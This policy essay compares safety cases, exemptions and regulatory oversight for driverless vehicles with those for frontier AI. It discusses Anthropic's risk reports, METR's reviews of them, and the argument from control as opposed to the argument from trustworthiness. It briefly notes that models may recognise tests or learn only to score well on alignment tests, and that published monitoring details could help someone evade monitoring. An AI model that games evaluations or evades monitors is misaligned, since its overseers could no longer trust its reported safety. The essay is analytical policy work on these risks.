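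A regulator would have to add new tests quickly. If NHTSA finishes its standard in 2029 and a new kind of failure appears in 2030, another round of proposals and comments could take years. NHTSA was already worried about this in 2020, when it suggested that new standards should contain more general requirements that would not need constant amendment. But more general requirements are harder to test objectively, and the 1972 ruling limits how general the agency can make them. A law on AI testing could avoid this problem by setting the procedure for choosing tests and leaving the choice to an expert body, which could change the tests as often as developers release new models.

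## Whether a developer's safety case can be relied on

A regulator writing a performance test has to work out in advance what could go wrong. With a safety case, the developer does most of that work and writes down why it believes the system is safe, so that others can check the reasoning. The developer usually knows the system better than anyone else, but it also wants to sell the product. Whether its safety case can be relied on therefore depends a lot on who checks it and what they can do if they find the argument weak.

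### A safety case for a robotaxi

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to answer NHTSA's complaint of July 2026 that driverless vehicles get in the way of emergency crews. Its top claim is that its service will not dangerously delay a fire engine, ambulance or police car anywhere in its operational design domain. Nobody could prove that directly, so the company divides it into narrower claims and gives evidence for each:

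| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognizes emergency vehicles and closed-off scenes. | Trials with sirens, flares and cones, by day and at night |
| It then pulls over or takes another route. | Simulations, track tests and a review of past encounters on the road |
| If a car blocks the way regardless, a remote helper moves it within two minutes. | Timed drills with a fire department |
| Software updates do not undo any of this. | A company rule that engineers repeat the trials before each release |

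The company argues that its cars will seldom block a crew and that any delay will be short. Even if all the evidence in the table is sound, it doesn't show how long delays would last when many cars stop at once, because each drill involved a single car. Suppose the company has ten remote helpers, and each needs two minutes to free a car. If a power cut darkens the traffic signals and 200 cars stop at once, each helper will have 20 cars to free, and the last ones will block the road for 40 minutes.

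Smart Cities Dive describes a similar case in San Francisco, where some of Waymo's cars stopped at dark signals and blocked traffic during a blackout. The imaginary company could hire more helpers, program the software to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, or suspend the service during power cuts. Each fix would require changing the service as well as the document.

A track test of one car would not have exposed this gap, because the problem is the number of helpers. A safety case can cover staffing, maintenance and how engineers approve updates, none of which a regulator can measure on a test track. The developer can also use it to explain why its tests are relevant, for example why software that recognizes a foam fire engine should recognize a real one. Two companies that use different sensors and operate in different cities can each make the argument that fits their own system.

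A safety case is much harder to evaluate than a test result. To interpret a test result, an official only has to compare a number with a threshold. The reader of a safety case has to judge whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together establish the top one. Small doubts also add up, so a reader who is 95 percent sure of each of five separate claims should be only about 77 percent sure of a conclusion that depends on all of them. The hardest part is noticing what the company left out. The blackout, for example, is not in the table, so a reader would have to know how robotaxi fleets fail to notice that it was missing.

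### A safety case for an AI model

A frontier developer might claim that its new model cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon, but it first has to define "novice" and "materially help". A novice could be someone with no laboratory training, and material help could mean a real improvement on what that person could do with a search engine and textbooks. The developer can then argue that the model lacks the necessary ability, that its safeguards stop novices from using that ability, or both.

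To support the argument from ability, the developer could ask untrained volunteers to attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. Half would use the internet alone, and half would also have a version of the model that does not refuse questions. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed with the internet alone and 6 of 40 succeed with the model. The developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But with groups this small, the result is roughly compatible both with a model that gives no help and with one that raises the success rate from 10 percent to nearly 30 percent. The developer would need to run a larger trial or make a more modest claim.

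The developer would also have to show that its testers got the model to perform as well as it can. If they stopped after a few poorly worded questions, even a capable model would seem weak.

The argument from safeguards might rest on a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The usual evidence is that experts tried hard to get past it and mostly failed. But the argument also requires that the classifier cover every conversation it should. Experts who test a classifier's judgment would not necessarily find a gap in its coverage, just as the fire department's drills did not involve a blackout. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and revised its rating of the risk from known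 chemical and biological weapons.

### What American bills and the UN regulation would require

The original text of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would bar a manufacturer from selling an ADS, or a vehicle equipped with one, without a safety case supporting its conclusion that the system presents no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, the operational design domain and the hazard analyses, and report how the system performed against the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria.

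The bill also lists competencies, and the safety case would have to explain how the vehicle meets each of them. An ADS would have to:

- perform the whole driving task within its domain, and recognize and respond when it reaches the limits
- detect pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users and respond appropriately
- respond to objects and events that matter for driving, including emergency vehicles and school buses
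- obey state and local traffic law
- come to a safe stop when necessary, if it drives without a human to fall back on.

The list also includes a cybersecurity plan. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to write a federal safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of an ADS. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain why to Congress.

Under the bill, a manufacturer would certify that it had completed a safety case and give it to NHTSA on request, but would not need the agency's approval. The bill therefore applies self-certification to an argument instead of a measurement. NHTSA could set "objective content requirements" and penalize companies that ignored them. It could easily check that a document contains a hazard analysis, but would find it very hard to judge objectively whether the analysis is any good. If a company included all the required content but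 argued badly, NHTSA would probably have to use its existing power over defects and show that the vehicle itself was unreasonably dangerous.

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called the provisions "problematic" at a congressional hearing because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. If NHTSA asks for a safety case only after a crash, the document can help investigators but arrives too late to prevent that crash. Still, the company would have put its reasoning in writing before it sold the car, so investigators could see whether it had considered the hazard that killed someone. A company that knew this might take more care. The bill would also reward companies for writing a safety case, since states could no longer ban the sale of a system that has one.

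The required contents also omit important subjects. Bilirakis's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), an alternative text dated February 8, lists four subjects that a safety case "may" include: the company's safety management system, its procedures for assessing updates, its monitoring of vehicles in use and what it has learned from experience. The original text does not list them. Under either version, the robotaxi company could leave out its claim about updates, and probably most of what it knows about its helpers. Uber could have left out the fact that it had no formal safety plan before the crash in Tempe. A safety case has the clearest advantage over a test on these subjects, so a duty that does not cover them is much less useful.

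The bill has not become law. A House subcommittee advanced it on February 10, 2026. The vote was 12 to 11, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). In mid-June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement on it, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

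Peters and her colleagues also describe a bill on automated trucks and buses, which another House committee approved 62 to 2 in May. It would require manufacturers to show through a safety case that their vehicles perform at least as safely as those with human drivers. This gives the safety case's reader a benchmark for the evidence, whereas people can disagree about which risks are unreasonable. But a new truck, like a new robotaxi, would not have driven enough miles for its manufacturer to prove that it causes fewer deaths.

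The UN regulation of June 24, 2026 is stricter. The draft on which NHTSA sought comments covered the manufacturer's test methods and required a safety management system and monitoring of vehicles in use, as well as a safety case. If a company's safety case claimed that its cars cleared the road in two minutes but they actually took ten, the company's own records should reveal the difference.

The United States voted for the regulation under a 1998 agreement on global vehicle rules. A country that votes for such a regulation must put it through its own rulemaking process and try to decide quickly, but does not have to adopt it. The law firm Covington (2026) calls the domestic rulemaking "a lengthy and uncertain process" and notes that NHTSA has said little about its plans. In an earlier case, the United States voted for a global regulation on protecting pedestrians in 2008, but NHTSA did not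 propose a domestic standard based on it until 2024.

NHTSA would also have to decide what makes a safety case "valid". In Europe, where a government authority approves vehicles before sale, an official can read the document, ask questions and refuse approval. An American manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, so it would need an objective test of whether its safety case was good enough, and nobody has devised one. NHTSA could more easily require the parts it can check, such as a monitoring system that collects certain data. That would still be more than either version of the SELF DRIVE Act requires in a safety case.

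### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases encourage people to look for the wrong evidence. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for signs of safety, whereas an engineer doing a traditional hazard analysis assumes that an accident can happen and works out how.

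The robotaxi company's third claim illustrates this. If a manager asks for evidence that helpers can move a car within two minutes, an engineer will arrange drills in which they do. But if the manager asks how the fleet could block a fire engine for half an hour, the engineer will probably soon think of a blackout. Leveson also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases improved safety, and that much of the support for them was opinion.

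The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft had carried this hazard for decades, and engineers had an excellent chance to discover it when the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005.

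*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to document that conclusion. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. A careful hazard analysis would have caught the danger that killed the crew.

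The Ministry of Defence also had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports or asking useful questions. Adding a second organization therefore accomplished very little.

Even a conscientious reviewer works mostly from documents the developer chose and understands the system far less well than the developer does. The developer can usually give an answer that sounds reasonable to someone who has known the product for a month. A reviewer who suspects a gap in the safety case may need an experiment to show that it matters, and may lack the data or computing power to run one.

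### UL 4600 and independent assessment

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having them written mostly by people who know the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind the writers to look for risks. A developer can address much of Leveson's objection by including the search for hazards in the safety case. For instance, the robotaxi company could pay a separate team to list ways its cars could block a fire engine, and explain in the safety case what it did about each.

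UL 4600, the 2020 standard for automated products, is largely an attempt to build such habits into the safety case. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, explaining why any it leaves out do not apply. The lists also help inexperienced reviewers. They cannot include a hazard that nobody has encountered, but "many vehicles stop at once" can be added as soon as it has happened to one company.

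UL 4600 also deals with claims that turn out to be false. The developer attaches measurements, called safety performance indicators, to its claims and sets a limit for each. If the robotaxi company claims that helpers clear the road within two minutes, it has to keep timing them after launch. If they regularly take five, the company knows that part of its argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. A regulator can ask for these specific measurements, and checking them requires much less expertise than judging the whole argument.

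UL 4600 requires independent assessment. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting, has long argued that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety, because people who built a system and are hurrying to launch it are badly placed to see what they missed. He thinks an assessor should look for weaknesses in the safety case's argument as well as check that it covers the required subjects. He has also urged regulators to make companies follow the safety standards that their own industry wrote. NHTSA's AV STEP would also have required every applicant to pay for an independent assessment.

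This addresses Leveson's criticism better than Haddon-Cave's. An outsider with no stake in the launch has less reason to believe the conclusion in advance, but QinetiQ was an outsider in the case Haddon-Cave reviewed. UL 4600 also lets a company use assessors on its own staff if they are sufficiently independent of the people who did the work. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a company to show the result to the public. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, published an outline of its claims in 2021 and announced in April 2025 that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route. Outsiders can judge whether the outline covers the right subjects, but it does not include the evidence.

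Britain's rules for offshore oil platforms give the reviewer more power. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred operators from running a platform until the safety regulator had accepted their safety case. The regulator's specialists can send a weak case back. It is hard to prove how many accidents this has prevented, which was one of Leveson's complaints, but the operator at least has to convince someone who can refuse, which neither UL 4600 nor the SELF DRIVE Act requires.

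### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began to adapt the method to frontier models in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published that March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments that a developer could make:

- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** The model might be able to, but the developer's safeguards would stop it.
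- **Trustworthiness.** The model could do it and has the opportunity, but will reliably behave well.
- **Deference.** A trustworthy AI adviser judges the model to be safe.

An inability argument is the easiest to support, because testers can look for a dangerous ability directly. In November 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer would identify the ways a model might help an attacker, choose tasks that represent each one, and show that the model does badly on them. The argument no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, and the developer then needs one of the other arguments.

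The European Union comes closest to legally requiring safety cases for AI. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter for developers of the most capable models. A company that signs that chapter agrees to write a model report explaining, with evidence, why it considers a new model's severe risks acceptable. It must also describe conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, much like the measurements in UL 4600. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on all such developers, and those that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply.

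The developer generally has to give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time it releases the model, although it may take up to 15 more working days if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The developer can release the model before the office has accepted the report. The office can demand more information, and the European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. This arrangement is stronger than the SELF DRIVE Act's because officials receive the document without having to ask for it. However, a model can reach millions of people before anyone at the office has finished reading the report, and the public may see only a summary.

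Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing such arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded in October 2025 that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report. METR had seen an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had interviewed employees (METR, 2025).

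The company's next reports were longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behavior. Based on each of these separately, it judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

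Four moderately reassuring pieces of evidence may not add up to a very reassuring one if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Two checks that each miss a problem 20 percent of the time will both miss it only 4 percent of the time if they are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they have the same blind spot. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If so, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading, because much of that experience consists of similar tests. Anthropic deserves credit for listing this limitation, but readers who trust the individual claims could easily be too confident about the conclusion.

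The report covers the Claude family of models and also includes Claude's assessment of the report's argument. That assessment may well reveal mistakes, but a reader worried that Claude is misaligned has little reason to be reassured by it.

### What METR found in Anthropic's argument

On October 20, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

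In Clymer's terms, METR accepted the argument from inability and found the arguments from control and trustworthiness much weaker. The conclusion was probably right for the July 2026 models, but Anthropic could not safely reuse the argument for a more capable one. The safety case method succeeded here despite the unfavorable review. Because Anthropic had written out its reasoning, METR could identify the part that the conclusion depended on and that would fail first as models became more capable. A test with a pass mark would have recorded only that the models were acceptable.

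The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that the company announced for METR staff that month. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about another danger, that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so they could no longer measure how capable the models were.

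On November 5 METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version and is based on much more access. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. Such a change can be reasonable, since early definitions are often clumsy, but readers have to ask whether the developer chose the criterion before or after it knew the result. The same applies to safety cases under the SELF DRIVE Act, which would also leave the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer.

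METR's greater access in November had a disadvantage for outsiders, who could see only part of the basis for its views. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it wanted to keep back confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing material. But it also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers could not check whether METR had chosen the right one. METR had seen far less for its October review, but had published all of it.

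The reviews were also slow. The November review appeared 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models it covers. By then, a frontier developer may be preparing a successor to which the main argument no longer applies. Reviewers also have to keep up with revisions to the document. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it assessed a version dated February 11 and another it received on March 3. METR (2026) promised a further update if the published text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

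Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that developers are ready to write safety cases that anyone could verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She points out that a company can report good scores on alignment tests when its training may only have taught the model to do well on them. She wants outside investigators to spend less time checking a developer's structured argument and more time producing their own evidence, as scientists do.

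This would reduce the confirmation bias that Leveson describes, because the investigators would choose the questions. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who do not profit from faster development, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also tell demanding evaluators from lenient ones. The Nimrod's independent adviser asked hardly any questions, and the customer might have noticed this if the adviser had been required to publish its questions and the answers.

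Publishing safety evidence about AI also carries risks. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring, and evidence about faster AI research could help competitors speed up, as Anthropic fears. A government reviewer could see such material under a duty of secrecy, as NHTSA does with carmakers' trade secrets. The public would then have to trust the reviewer's judgment, but the reviewer would not need the developer's permission to see the evidence.

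## Exemptions granted in return for data and supervision

Developers accept outside scrutiny more readily when they need something from the government. A company whose vehicle does not meet a federal safety standard needs an exemption before it can legally put that vehicle on the road, and NHTSA can attach conditions. The agency can limit where the vehicle operates, require reports on how it drives, and withdraw the exemption if the vehicle performs badly. The company can refuse these terms, but then it has to redesign the vehicle or keep it off public roads.

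### General and special exemptions

A general exemption lets a manufacturer sell vehicles or use them commercially, for instance to carry paying passengers. It is also called a Part 555 exemption, after the part of the federal regulations that covers it. The Vehicle Safety Act allows it on four grounds:

- Complying would cause the manufacturer substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
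- The exemption would help someone develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
- The exemption would help someone develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, only companies that made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year can apply on the grounds of hardship, and a hardship exemption lasts up to three years. An exemption on any of the other three grounds lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA must publish each application, invite comments and explain its decision.

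The grounds for exemption require different levels of safety. *Safety Exemptions and the Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Vehicles* (Skorup and Huddleston 2019), a Mercatus Center comment, points out that the low-emission ground permits some loss of safety, as long as the loss is not unreasonable. Many robotaxis are electric, so their makers could use this looser test for a reason unrelated to how well the software drives.

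NHTSA grants special exemptions for purposes such as research, demonstrations and racing, and decides on them by letter through a quicker process. From 2016 through 2025, it issued them for more than 460 imported vehicles with an ADS, in over 360 projects across 31 states. The projects averaged little more than one vehicle each, so most were small trials.

### The Zoox exemption

Amazon's Zoox makes a robotaxi with two rows of seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox at first certified that the vehicle met every applicable standard. NHTSA doubted this, asked Zoox to provide the basis for its certification in September 2022, and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox a special exemption for demonstrations and closed the inquiry. In return, it required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied with the standards.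 Zoox applied for a general exemption later that month and received it after eleven months.

The general exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and covers parts of eight standards. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* lists what NHTSA waived, including requirements for wipers, defrosters, mirrors, manual brake controls, sun visors and the placement of an airbag warning label. Zoox relied on the fourth ground, and NHTSA (2026) agreed that the standards would keep the company from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

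NHTSA was more confident in Zoox's hardware than in its driving software. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the software would "operate appropriately". The agency had reason to worry, as Zoox had recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles earlier that month because they might not detect heavy smoke. The recall followed a letter from NHTSA about emergency scenes.

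Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States, and publish maps of where the vehicles operate. It still needs any required state and local approvals before it can charge fares.

The letter for the earlier demonstration exemption shows in more detail what data NHTSA can obtain this way. NHTSA (2025) set 28 conditions. Zoox could not charge revenue-generating fares or drive in heavy rain or fog, and it could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had submitted a full month of data and met with the agency. It had to report a crash or injury within one business day and supply video as soon as practicable. It had five business days to report lesser trouble, such as a traffic citation or a vehicle that sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and needed help. Each month it also had to report:

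- the miles each vehicle had driven
- each time the software switched off unexpectedly or a person gave it unplanned help
- each loss of contact with the operations center that lasted more than 15 seconds
- each time a vehicle braked or sped up harder than 0.5 g, which changes its speed by about 11 miles per hour in one second (or a lower limit if the vehicle could not brake that hard).

With these reports, NHTSA can calculate how often per mile the software needs help and whether that rate falls after an update. The general crash reporting order does not supply the mileage needed for this. The reports can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. If the software starts losing contact with the operations center twice as often, NHTSA can ask why before 20 vehicles block a road.

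The public sees much less. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox asked for confidential treatment of parts of its application, so the public file contains redacted versions. The public copy of the demonstration letter also has gaps and omits one of the 28 conditions entirely.

### Earlier petitions and the new operational authorizations

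NHTSA used to handle such applications very slowly. The delivery company Nuro applied in October 2018 and didn't receive its exemption until February 2020, even though its vehicle was a fairly easy case because it carried groceries instead of people and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) waived three requirements of the standard for low-speed vehicles, partly on the ground available for low-emission vehicles.

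General Motors had less success. In January 2018 it applied for an exemption for a driverless version of its Chevrolet Bolt, but NHTSA didn't ask for public comments until March 2019. GM gave up on that petition and applied again in February 2022 for the Origin, a robotaxi designed for its subsidiary Cruise. NHTSA never ruled on the second petition, and in July 2024 GM shelved the Origin, citing regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of using a new Bolt. EVmagz reports that Ford also withdrew a petition after a long delay.

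The Origin had problems besides the delay. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. A quick approval in 2022 might have put many Origins on the road before anyone discovered how the software behaved after such a collision. But NHTSA left the petition unanswered rather than refusing it because of a danger it had found, so GM had no indication of what to fix.

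NHTSA (2025) blamed the delays partly on its habit of writing one fixed set of conditions for a vehicle's whole life. Officials had to set terms in advance for what the software might be able to do years later. Terms that limited it to a few quiet streets would soon be too restrictive, but terms that allowed highways and snow would permit driving it could not yet handle.

Under the new method, the exemption contains one permanent condition, which subjects the vehicles to NHTSA's continuing oversight. The details go into a separate document, the operational authorization, which NHTSA can replace. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the exemption, based on what the software can do at that time. For example, the first authorization might cover dry streets in Las Vegas at up to 45 miles per hour. If the developer later wants the vehicles to drive in rain, it can submit evidence and ask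 for a wider authorization. If the vehicles begin stopping in front of fire engines, NHTSA can narrow the authorization to keep them off certain streets.

This also gives NHTSA a milder response to a problem than canceling the exemption. The agency can end an exemption only if it finds that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the purposes of the Act, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. Ending an exemption would shut down an entire service, so officials might hesitate to do it over a moderate fault. The conditions also outlast the two-year period. A vehicle that Zoox builds under the exemption in 2028 remains subject to them for as long as it exists.

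However, this flexibility gives the public less say in the decision. People submitted 120 comments on Zoox's original application. NHTSA publishes later authorizations when it issues them, but does not promise in its guidance to take comments first, even though an expansion from one district to ten cities could matter more than the original grant.

Most of the evidence on software is also optional. NHTSA only suggests that applicants describe their safety case, the results of any outside assessments, and how many vehicles each remote assistant oversees. AV STEP would have required an outside assessment. An applicant that omits the safety case risks refusal, because it must still persuade NHTSA that the exemption is in the public interest.

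The libertarian magazine Reason has a different worry, that rules for everyone will end up suiting Zoox. Its reasons are that Zoox is the first company with such an exemption and that NHTSA says its oversight can evolve as Zoox's technology advances. NHTSA's statement is about the conditions on Zoox's own vehicles, which ought to fit Zoox. The worry is more reasonable for the future performance standard, because NHTSA will know much more about Zoox's approach than about a competitor's.

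### Whether to raise the cap to 90,000

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 per manufacturer per year. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also asked Congress in July 2026 to "lift restrictive deployment caps", as Fischer recounts. At the same time, he asked for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing.

The best argument for a higher cap is that it would let manufacturers spread their fixed costs over more vehicles. A factory, its tools and the design of a new vehicle cost about the same whether the company builds 2,500 vehicles or 50,000. Zoox designed its California plant to build more than 10,000 a year, so the cap would leave three-quarters of its capacity unused. A company that puts its software in an ordinary car has no such limit, and that car's fixed costs are spread over everyone who buys the model.

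Skorup and Huddleston cite a Mercatus model in which a 10 percent delay in the spread of automated vehicles leads to about 34,000 additional deaths over 30 years. But the cap only delays vehicles of unusual design, and a developer with safe software can save the same lives by putting it in a conventional car, as Waymo does.

Opponents can point out that a fault could do much more harm in a larger fleet. Suppose each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year. At the national death rate, human drivers covering the same distance as 2,500 robotaxis would cause about 1.4 deaths a year, and those covering the same distance as 90,000 would cause about 49. If the software were twice as deadly as human drivers, the smaller fleet would cause one or two extra deaths a year and the larger one about 49. If it were half as deadly, the smaller fleet would save less than one life a year and the larger one about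 25.

The case for a high limit therefore depends on knowing which kind of software it is, and a fleet of 2,500 can help show this. Such a fleet would drive 125 million miles in a year, and human drivers would injure roughly 100 people over that distance. A large difference in injuries would be obvious by then, although a difference in deaths would not. Congress could let a company's limit rise in stages as such evidence accumulates, much as Zoox had to supply a month of data before it could run more than 50 demonstration vehicles. This seems better than a flat limit of 90,000, which would leave it to NHTSA alone to hold back a fleet through its authorizations, or a permanent limit of 2,500, which would punish a company whose vehicles had proved safe.

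For now the cap hardly restricts Zoox, which had only 105 vehicles in July 2026. It may affect investors' plans more than the number of vehicles on the road.

### Companies that need no exemption

NHTSA can make this trade only with companies that need an exemption from a standard. Waymo's current fleet doesn't need one because it consists of modified conventional cars, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA can require Zoox to report every inappropriate stop because Zoox's vehicle has no brake pedal. A company could avoid this requirement by putting the same software in a car with a pedal, even though the pedal does nothing to prevent such stops.

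Companies have moved in that direction. Cruise planned to replace the Origin with the Bolt, and Nuro won its exemption but later turned to supplying software for other companies' vehicles, including a conventional Lucid SUV for Uber. They had several commercial reasons, but as a result NHTSA's strictest supervision applies to an unusual vehicle with a small fleet, while most driverless miles are driven outside that supervision.

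Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complies with all applicable federal standards. The company began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. The audit will examine how far Tesla relied on the view that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but that the public version of its answers contains no information.

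If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, other makers of vehicles without manual controls will have little reason to apply for an exemption, and Zoox will have accepted supervision that its competitor avoided. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla may have to recall the vehicles or seek an exemption. NHTSA's earlier inquiry into Zoox took more than two years, so a company that certifies its vehicles under a disputed reading can carry passengers for a long time before it learns whether it was entitled to.

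NHTSA is also giving up its bargaining position by modernizing the standards. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that once this work is done, exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary". The change is sensible, but new vehicles like Zoox's would then go on sale without operational authorizations or monthly reports. Unless NHTSA had finished its performance standard by then, or required the data from everyone, it would know less about new fleets than it does now.

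### What a government could offer AI developers

Few binding standards apply to frontier AI developers in the United States, so the government would have to offer them something other than exemptions in return for data.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out products under supervision while the government relaxes some rules. Under Cruz's bill, a company could ask the White House science office to waive a federal rule that stood in the way of its AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and its plans for reducing them, and report harmful incidents. A waiver would last two years and be renewable for up to ten years in total. The agency that enforces the rule would review the request, but the company could appeal a refusal to the White House office.

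The bill would help a company whose product conflicts with an existing rule, such as a maker of diagnostic software, but it would give the government little power over a developer that releases a general chatbot and needs no waiver. Critics also object to the appeal process, because it could let a political office overrule the experts who know why a rule exists. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January.

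The European Union has more to offer companies in return, because its AI Act imposes binding duties. The Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, develops and tests its system under supervision, and receives a report that it can use to help show compliance. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act during the trial, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The duties remain in force, so the EU concedes less than the US would under Cruz's bill.

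Member states were supposed to have their sandboxes running by August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to extend the deadline by about a year. The sandboxes mainly suit systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or medicine, and small companies, which get priority and generally free access. Frontier developers answer to the EU's AI Office for their general models and have less to gain from a national sandbox.

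AI developers might be more interested in protection from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some claims over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models. California's SB 813 came closer to rewarding evaluation. As first proposed in 2025, it would have given developers a defense against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified them. California did not enact it that year, and the RISE Act has not passed either.

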